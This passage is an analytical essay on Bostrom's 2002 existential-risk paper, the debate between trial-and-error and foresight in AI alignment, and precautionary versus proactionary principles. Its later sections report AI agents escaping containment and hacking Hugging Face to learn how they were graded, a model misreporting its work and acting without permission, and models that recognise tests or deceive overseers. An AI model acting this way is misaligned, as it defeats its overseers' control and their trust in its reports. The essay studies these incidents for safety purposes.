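# Bostrom's 2002 recommendations for reducing existential risk, and what became of them

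## The 2002 paper and its six recommendations

An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which also sorted the possible disasters into four classes and ended with six recommendations for what to do about them. Earlier writers had mostly taken one danger at a time, such as nuclear war or an asteroid. Bostrom treated the dangers as a single category with features in common. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) date the field from his paper.

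The paper began as a talk Bostrom gave in April 2001 to a special-interest group at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit focused on nanotechnology. On 12 May Bostrom (2001) posted what he called a "presentable version" online. In a note to Foresight's readers, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether it might develop into a white paper for the institute. Instead, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it on 1 March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale's philosophy department, three years before he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

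### The definition and the four classes

Bostrom measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is how many people it threatens, intensity is how badly it would hit each of them, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely it is. Scope and intensity together make a grid of six boxes, which Bostrom fills with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
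| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence is terminal for the prisoner because it irreversibly limits the life he can hope to live, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. Applied to the bottom right-hand box, this sense of "terminal" defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

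Bostrom does not count a disaster as an existential risk if humanity could eventually recover from it. He therefore classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify either. The first atomic test does qualify, because some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom always uses probability in a subjective sense, and he considers the risk real at the time because nobody can act on knowledge they do not yet have.

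He then divides existential disasters into four classes by how they end:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design.
- Crunches: human life goes on in some form, but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
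- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

Three of the four categories refer to posthumanity, which builds a philosophical assumption into the definition. Beard and Torres trace it to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. If humanity stopped developing technology for good, that would itself be an existential disaster on Bostrom's terms, a crunch that he calls "technological arrest". Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research. Bostrom, who thanks Joy for discussions, could accept delay but not a permanent halt to technology in general. Readers who see nothing tragic in a future of ordinary humans with ordinary lifespans will not share his starting point,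 but quite a lot of the policy advice holds without it, since the bangs are bad on nearly anybody's view.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition of existential risk is far too strict because it classes genocide as "local". It says he makes matters worse by calling the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Bostrom does add that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor, so the grid alone does not commit him to indifference. The objection is stronger against how he uses the grid, because a reader who treats it as a list of priorities will put very little effort into preventing genocide. The chapter also complains that nobody would be left to verify an event that met the definition. This is true of bangs but not of crunches or shrieks, which leave plenty of witnesses.

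*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because public debate often shifts between different kinds of harm. This would make the term clearer, but it would exclude a stable worldwide tyranny, which Bostrom plainly wanted to include. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) returns to the 2002 wording and distinguishes extinction from existential risk. It counts human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also destroy the relevant prospects for humanity's future. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's definition perhaps the most canonical to date.

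### How likely he thought it was

Bostrom describes two routes to an estimate. The direct one is to list the ways in which things could go wrong, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The sum works if each p is the chance that a given disaster is the one that happens, because no two of those outcomes can both occur. Bostrom gives no values for these probabilities, only a rough ranking of the risks within each class.

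The indirect route relies on general features of the world, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. This absence suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring society is extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead of us, humanity will probably not get past it. Bostrom concedes that it may well lie behind us, in the early evolution of life, so the argument is largely inconclusive for now. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if life dies out on nearly every planet like Earth, any observers will find themselves on a planet where it survived.

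He concludes from this that setting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion and says he has no room to set out the details, so readers cannot check how he got from his arguments to the figure. He also gives no time period for it. *Endgame Philosophy* faults him for ranking probabilities without calculating any, and seems right on this point. In a 2003 book, the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation perhaps an even chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres dismiss that estimate as having little scientific value, and the same criticism seems to apply to Bostrom's.

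His case for action does not depend on that estimate, though. He writes that even at about 1%, the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. His argument therefore rests less on the probability, which is a guess, than on the value of the future, for which he has philosophical arguments.

### Why nanotechnology is the running example

Bostrom lists the bangs roughly in order of how probable he thinks they are, though he presents the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we live in, a badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus. Asteroids and runaway global warming come last.

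Bostrom means molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom, under precise control. This is much more ambitious than the fine powders and coatings now called nanotechnology. The central device would be an assembler, a hypothetical general-purpose machine that, given a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy, could make a wide range of objects to atomic precision, including rigid parts. Bostrom expects the mature technology to allow bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. Someone who deliberately released such robots could destroy the biosphere.

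He thinks accidents of the same kind, known popularly as "gray goo", are a smaller worry than deliberate misuse. Engineers can guard against accidents, for example by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but a malicious builder would leave such a safeguard out.

This technology is close to a worst case for policy. The destructive robot looks easier to build than a defence against it, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability before a defence was deployed. Inspectors can look for the rare isotopes and large, conspicuous plants that nuclear weapons require, but an assembler might need neither. Because the robots copy themselves, a single release could be enough. Bostrom returns to the example when he discusses treaties, the use of force and the order in which technologies should arrive, and each time it shows the weakness of ordinary regulation. His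 first audience may also have influenced his choice of example, since his note to Foresight's readers advertised the "particular attention" he gave to destructive uses of nanotechnology.

Artificial intelligence has a smaller but not negligible part in the paper. Bostrom had earlier defined superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect that greatly outperforms even the most gifted humans in practically every field, including scientific invention, practical wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what such an intellect would run on. It could be a program written from scratch or an "upload", a human mind copied from its brain into a computer and then enhanced.

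In his example of how this could go wrong, we tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does what we told it to do, but the goal we gave it was mistaken. The person wanted the solution as one small aim among many and would have given it up long before anyone died for it, whereas the machine put it above everything else. Researchers now call the task of avoiding such failures alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

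Alignment in this sense would not remove every danger on Bostrom's list. He also describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and permanently imposes its own peculiar values on the world. The result may be what he calls a "shriek", even though the system does exactly what the group intends.

### The six recommendations

Bostrom puts his advice in the paper's last section and calls it "tentative". The advice draws throughout on the economic idea of a global public good, a benefit that everyone in the world receives whether or not they paid for it. Such goods tend to be undersupplied. Suppose that a safety programme costs $10 billion and brings $100 billion in benefits, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 5% of the world's people would receive only $5 billion of those benefits, so it has no selfish reason to fund the programme alone,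 even though the world would gain ten times the cost. The problem is worse for existential risk, because most of the people who would benefit may not have been born yet and cannot pay.

The six recommendations, in Bostrom's order, are these:

1. Raise the profile of existential risks. Bostrom wants more research, both on particular dangers and on the general questions of ethics, method and policy, and enough public awareness for a constructive debate about countermeasures. He remarks that scholars have written more about the dung fly.
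2. Create a framework for international action. Ideally all people would share the cost and responsibility fairly, but any system that delivers something near the right amount of protection would do.
3. Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action. If a state insists on developing a technology that could end the world, and refuses adequate regulation after all persuasion has failed, a powerful nation or coalition may have to use force against it.
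4. Pursue differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies.
5. Support programmes that directly reduce specific risks. His examples include surveys of asteroids, better defences against epidemics, and a public watchdog over potentially hazardous physics experiments.
6. Adopt "maxipok" as a rule of thumb for moral action: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

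The proposals range from funding an asteroid survey, which is a budget item, to attacking a sovereign state that has not yet attacked anyone, which is close to the gravest act a government can take. Bostrom's confidence also varies. He thinks some of the lesser risks can be countered fairly cheaply, and he describes maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb. He is far less tentative about preemption in the extreme case than the section's label suggests, and calls it a responsibility that nations must not shirk.

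The middle three also depend on one another. Bostrom wants a treaty because national laws give little safety if a less scrupulous country presses on. He turns to force because some countries may never sign. He turns to the order of inventions because he doubts that anyone can stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, though governments and researchers can still influence its timing. All of this rests on his claim that humanity cannot learn to handle existential risks by trial and error.

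Space colonisation is not among the six recommendations. Bostrom mentions it elsewhere in the paper, once as a danger, but never recommends it there as a way to reduce existential risk.

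## Learning from failure: the case against trial and error and the case for iterative alignment

People usually make a technology safer by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Bostrom thinks this method fails for existential risks. If he is wrong, governments can wait for a warning and respond to it, and there is much less need for treaties or preemptive force against technologies that have not yet caused harm. The question also matters to AI developers, who improve their systems largely by deploying them and correcting the faults that turn up.

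### The 2002 premise

Trial and error works only when people survive a mistake, find out what went wrong and try something else. Nobody survives extinction, and people living through another existential disaster, such as a permanent tyranny, can no longer change course. Bostrom therefore calls it "unworkable" to deal with existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience.

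Bostrom argues that people's attitudes to risk grew out of repeated experience with hazards like dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, the two world wars and smallpox. Apart from the rare asteroid or comet impact, he thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, so neither evolution nor culture has prepared people for them. He suspects that people don't fear these risks enough because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster. He also warns that institutions, moral norms and security policies built for smaller dangers may not work against existential risks.

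Bostrom concludes that governments must anticipate new types of threat, take "decisive preventive action" before anything has gone wrong, and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so.

The first step in Bostrom's argument, that nobody can learn from a terminal disaster after it happens, is close to a truism. It isn't enough for his conclusion, because people may still be able to learn about such a disaster beforehand from smaller accidents. His own paper contains an example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but the accident led scientists to suspect that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Bostrom tells the story to show how hard it is to contain dangerous knowledge, since the researchers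 quickly published their work. It also shows that a survivable mistake can teach people about a much worse one.

Foresight is also limited, because specific predictions cannot protect humanity against risks nobody has imagined. Bostrom's list of possible causes of extinction includes "something unforeseen", and he says it would be foolish to feel confident that anyone has already imagined all the significant risks.

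### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had already given the opposing view its best-known defence in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm, while resilience means learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better choice. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind".

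Part of his case, as the reference website Contemporary Thinkers summarises it, was that most improvements in medicine, public health and product design came from trial and error, and that regulations imposing the "safest" known practice stop that process. He also thought that prevention could backfire. If a regulator bans a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may switch to a much less well understood substitute, and a rule meant to make the public a little safer could leave it much worse off.

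Nuclear power was an awkward case for Wildavsky. In April 1979, just after the breakdown at the Three Mile Island reactor, Wildavsky (1979) asked in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, whether the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it had not. Later, in the book, he and Elizabeth Nichols devoted a chapter to whether adding safety devices to nuclear plants makes them safer.

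Like Bostrom, Wildavsky thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Bostrom started from the same premise in 2002, but he expected this condition to hold more often. Wildavsky and Weiner present it as an exception to ordinary decisions, one that can arise when people merely lose confidence in their institutions or come to see their surroundings as precarious. Bostrom thought new technology was about to make it a lasting feature of the century.

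Wildavsky's worry about bad predictions still applies, though. Bostrom asks for the most foresight about technologies that nobody has built, which are the ones people have the least experience with. A government that acts on a wrong forecast might suppress something that would have protected people. Bostrom can hardly dismiss this, because he classes a permanent halt to technology as an existential disaster. Supporters of precautionary and proactionary rules have a separate dispute about when uncertainty alone justifies a restriction.

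### Two calculations

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that an activity carries a 1% chance of ruin each time anyone tries it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving one trial is 0.99, so the chance of surviving 100 in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each trial carries an independent 1% risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin passes one half at the 69th trial. A risk that seems tolerable once is therefore a bad one to take repeatedly.

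The survivors also learn very little. If 1,000 civilisations took this gamble, about 366 would survive, each with a hundred successes and no failure to study. Many would probably conclude that the activity was safe, even though anyone who survives a terminal risk will have a record without failures.

The total risk is much lower if the activity also produces near misses that people learn from. Suppose the first trial carries a 1% risk, and people learn enough to halve the risk after every trial. The risks then add up to no more than 2%, and the chance of surviving any number of trials never falls below about 98%. On these numbers, Wildavsky is right if dangerous activities produce small errors that people can understand and learn from before a catastrophe. Otherwise, Bostrom is right.

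The second calculation concerns how much a clean set of tests can prove. Engineers test a system 300 times and see no failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, and any higher failure rate would make the clean run even less likely. So the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests.

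Although a bound of 1% is reassuring for a minor fault, it is useless for a terminal one, as the first calculation showed. The engineers would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million. The result also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. For example, three hundred clean runs on dry roads put no limit on how often a car will skid on ice.

### The first critical try

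In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, stated a version of Bostrom's premise for AI. He argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He expects that people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and he would settle for a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks there will be no retries, and not much time either, because competitors will reach the same level of ability within a few years of the leader.

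Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than Bostrom's 2002 claim and easier to defend. He accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems whose failures kill nobody, but he doubts that it will carry over to more powerful ones. Developers train a system by letting it make mistakes and marking them as wrong, but they can't do this with a fatal mistake. They therefore have to train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and its good behaviour has to persist when it becomes much more capable and has options it never had before.

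Some faults may not show up until after the jump. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive the people checking it. He expects this from a superintelligence, but sees no reason it should appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Other faults might vanish after a first patch and come back in a more capable system. Developers could try to provoke the dangerous faults early, in the laboratory, but he thinks this works only if they predict every fault that matters, produce each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still hold in the stronger one. He doubts anyone will do all of this.

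The obvious reply is that, although developers get only one chance at the last step, that step could be small. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers will reach the critical system with a long record of faults found and fixed, and it will look much like its predecessor. A single enormous leap would leave them with no such record. Much therefore depends on how fast progress is and whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually or all at once.

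### Iterative deployment and resilience

This reply is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI systems in steps and correcting the faults each step reveals. OpenAI describes one such cycle in a post about models that work on a task for a long time with little supervision. A model used inside the company had taken misaligned actions. OpenAI found that one cause was that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also built tests from the incidents and found that a model that did better on those tests behaved more safely in actual use.

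The memory fault is the most persuasive example in favor of iterative deployment, because it is hard to imagine anyone deducing it from first principles. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the troublesome sessions with a new monitor running. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. This result is weaker evidence, since OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards on cases it already knew about.

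The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starting with a criticism of forecasting. They say that estimating a probability requires either a record of similar events, as a car insurer has, or a precise model, as a poker player has, and that neither exists for AI risk. Forecasters instead offer personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

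Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. This includes measures set up before the harm occurs, such as early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, whistleblower protection, and defences against particular dangers such as cyberattacks. They oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies or governments, partly because everyone would then depend on a small number of safeguards. If someone leaked a model or an alignment technique failed, there might be little else to prevent harm.

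Resilience in this sense assumes that the system survives the shock, so it is no answer to Bostrom's argument about truly terminal disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly concede this. They admit that some of the measures they favour, such as the open release of models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures because they do not expect AI to develop in that way.

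The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes these expectations directly in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply rejects several claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Both camps are willing to learn from errors, but they disagree about what kind of systems are coming, and therefore about whether the errors will stay small enough to learn from.

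Much of this debate depends on the empirical question of whether faults in weaker AI systems predict faults in stronger ones. If they do, developers can reduce the risk by learning from each generation's near misses. Otherwise, a developer could fix every visible fault and still know little about the next system.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known test so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of them got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Nobody had asked them to. Trial and error depends on failures like this one, which was serious but killed no one.

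OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, said that the incident had added urgency to the company's work on safeguards across all stages of training. Another reason was early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI was in effect assuming an answer to the empirical question, because this policy makes sense only if small runs are a guide to large ones.

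OpenAI's monitoring has improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that when the company replayed the recorded activity from July with its new safeguards in place, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the engineers knew what they were looking for. In a new incident in September, which was a fairer test, a model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human began investigating three minutes later.

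The alarm worked in September, but the containment had failed again, two months after the first escape and despite weeks of work to strengthen it. OpenAI paused its frontier training and restarted it on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The agents it sent to attack the new arrangement still found ways out of the isolated machines, which OpenAI says it has since closed. By November the company had drawn the general lesson, set out in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The paper describes several layers of protection, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

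*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that the summer's events support what it calls the continuity hypothesis. As is supposed to happen when people learn from error, the rogue agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely.

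This evidence is skewed towards agents that are bad at hiding what they do, because those are the ones that get caught. A record of known incidents would contain many of them even if many other agents went undetected. The incidents are evidence that some dangerous behaviour appears early and visibly, but not that all of it does, and Yudkowsky's central example was a system that conceals its faults.

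AI as Normal Technology also admits that its earlier analysis paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to releasing it widely. The analysis also underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Trial and error only helps if people apply the lessons, and according to the newsletter, OpenAI could have prevented the July incident with methods that people already knew about.

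In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in its series. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reproduces remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests caught these faults before the public got the model, which supports iterative methods. But anyone who had judged the new model by the old one would have been too optimistic. The episode is a small, survivable example of what Yudkowsky worries about, a successor that behaves worse than the system before it.

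Governments have also begun to develop routines for handling such events. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. Bostrom feared that institutions shaped by familiar disasters would be unready for new ones. The agencies drew on older rules for ordinary cybersecurity incidents, but they wrote these practices for AI agents that act without instruction, at a time when the damage is still modest.

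### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI names aviation and nuclear power as the examples to follow.

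The proposal requires a developer to show in advance, through a safety case, why a failure is unlikely, instead of carrying on by trial and error until something goes wrong. This is much closer to Bostrom's demand for foresight, and it comes from a company that has relied heavily on fixing faults after they appear. OpenAI also wants the documentation before training continues, which is earlier than in the definition from Feakins and colleagues, which is about deploying a system. The July incident took place during an evaluation.

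Safety cases are mostly an aspiration for now. OpenAI calls them a "north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft engineer can rely on a new wing obeying the same physics as the last one. A safety case for a new AI model has to get most of its evidence from the previous level of capability, and that evidence is worth less if new complexity emerges at each level. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* pointed out.

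One of the guidelines deals with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block further progress. By the earlier arithmetic, if a model passes 300 tests but recognises a fifth of them and behaves well for that reason, only 240 provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The bound on its failure rate then rises from 1% to about 1.2%, which is tolerable. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only 30 are informative and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, however many tests it passes.

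Developers can sometimes detect this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. The September guidelines would hide this reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards during training, because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to stop writing it. The safeguard depends on future models continuing to state their intentions, and a clean record from current models does not guarantee that they will.

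## Precautionary and proactionary principles in the transhumanist debate

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Transhumanists were already arguing in the early 2000s about who should bear that burden. They hoped that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and intelligent machines would cure ageing and greatly extend human abilities, but many also thought these technologies might kill everyone. They could not decide how to handle such technologies simply by favouring progress.

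### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, started the argument with an essay in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, and that small groups could make them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy considered two ways out, escaping into space and building defensive shields, and rejected both. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that develops them first may end up arming its enemies.

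Joy admitted that the new case was harder. Governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody could cleanly separate the peaceful uses from the military ones. Inspectors would have to examine commercial research on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and thought the system would also need scientists willing to blow the whistle even if they suffered for it.

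The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Though an optimist, he was not especially complacent, and Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) collected the usual replies to Joy, including that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and would deprive people of enormous benefits. The poorest might reasonably accept more risk than the rich, because they had more to gain. A ban could also increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and weakening those who obeyed it. Bostrom preferred to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

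These are good replies to a "blanket ban", but Joy's proposal was narrower. According to the FAQ, he wanted to stop research in all three fields, while in his essay he wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within them. He never listed these technologies, so a government that agreed with him would not have known what to prohibit.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Joy's critics often treated him as an advocate of the precautionary principle, a family of widely differing rules that call for restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful.

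The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rule is fairly modest, since it removes one excuse for inaction but leaves governments to decide whether a measure is worth its cost.

The Wingspread statement, from a meeting of scientists and activists in the late 1990s, goes much further. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, including a minor or temporary one. It calls for precautions even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

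Bostrom discusses the subject only in a footnote to the 2002 paper. He thinks the "core wisdom" of precaution is that people must act on their best subjective estimate of a risk. He adds that stronger versions, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

The first atomic test shows the difference. Joy reports a revised calculation that put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Under a strict burden of proof, the builders would have had to stop until they could rule this out. Bostrom's version would instead require them to calculate the expected loss, which was over 6,000 lives in a world of more than two billion people, not counting anyone born later. They could then weigh that loss against the benefits of the test. They might still decide against it, but the decision would depend on the stakes rather than on who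 bore the burden of proof.

### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of modern transhumanism, wanted to replace the precautionary principle altogether. His alternative grew out of an online summit that his Extropy Institute held in 2004, with Kurzweil among the keynote participants. The first public draft by More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, has seven clauses:

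1. Freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural risks, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Estimate what people would lose by abandoning a technology, along with the costs and risks of the substitutes.
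6. Consider a restriction only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe. Discount the harm if people could adapt to it, and keep the restriction in proportion.
7. When choosing between restrictions, put intelligent life before other species and human health before the environment. Put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.

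A revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), lists ten component principles, although it gives the number as nine. The most useful addition is a trigger that makes officials reopen a decision once conditions may have changed, because bans tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. By November, More was circulating an "almost-final version" and halfway through a book on the subject.

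The fifth clause is the most persuasive. Econlib (2007) traced More's whole discussion to opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. People who die because nobody developed a good drug usually don't know that this is why, so they can't complain as the victims of a bad drug can. More accuses supporters of precaution of imagining the worst case for a new technology while assuming that nothing bad will follow from refusing it. He thinks that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

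That last charge is strongest against a third version of the precautionary principle, which More prints beside the Wingspread wording without naming a source. This version would forbid any new technology until scientists had proved it harmless, a test hardly anything could pass. The Rio wording already accounts for costs and excludes trivial harms, so much of his criticism does not apply to it, although he calls every version inadequate.

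More's first clause has the same weakness as the Wingspread rule. Each settles in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Bostrom wrote his footnote before More's principle existed, but the objection in it applies equally to both.

### A reversible harm and a terminal one

Two hypothetical cases show where the rules differ. In the first, a new detergent has a 10% chance of causing a rash that clears up when people stop using it. If it does, treatment and recalls would cost $100 million. The expected harm is therefore $10 million, far less than the detergent's $1 billion in benefits, so it is well worth introducing.

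The second invention would save a million lives but has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives.

| Rule | Detergent | Life-saving invention |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Does not apply, because the harm is minor and reversible | Doubt is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions |
| Wingspread | Take precautions; the maker must show that it is safe | Take precautions; the inventor must show that it is safe |
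| More | Go ahead, and compensate anyone who gets a rash | Go ahead, unless critics prove that the risk is significant |
| Best estimate | Go ahead | Depends on whether future people count |

The Wingspread rule treats the two cases much the same, which is too strict for a rash. More's clauses are sensible about the rash, which people can easily adapt to, but they make it very hard to stop the second invention. One in 10,000 may not be a "significant" probability, and because the risk is hypothetical, it ranks below proven threats, even though no terminal risk can be proven in time to help.

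A generous reader could take "significant" to mean significant given the stakes, and More asks for measures in proportion to both probability and magnitude. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so his discount for adaptation would be zero. His seventh clause also gives priority to irreversible effects. But the same clause favours immediate and more certain threats, and Bostrom's worst risks were distant and uncertain as well as irreversible. More's principle does not settle which consideration should take priority.

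The best estimate depends on whose lives are counted. If only people now alive count, the invention saves 200,000 more lives than it takes on average. Adding a single future generation of the same size doubles the expected loss to 1.6 million, which is more than the number of lives saved. Bostrom counts future generations, so this is an easy case for him. Repeating the gamble makes it worse, because small chances of ruin accumulate.

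### Fuller and risk as an opportunity

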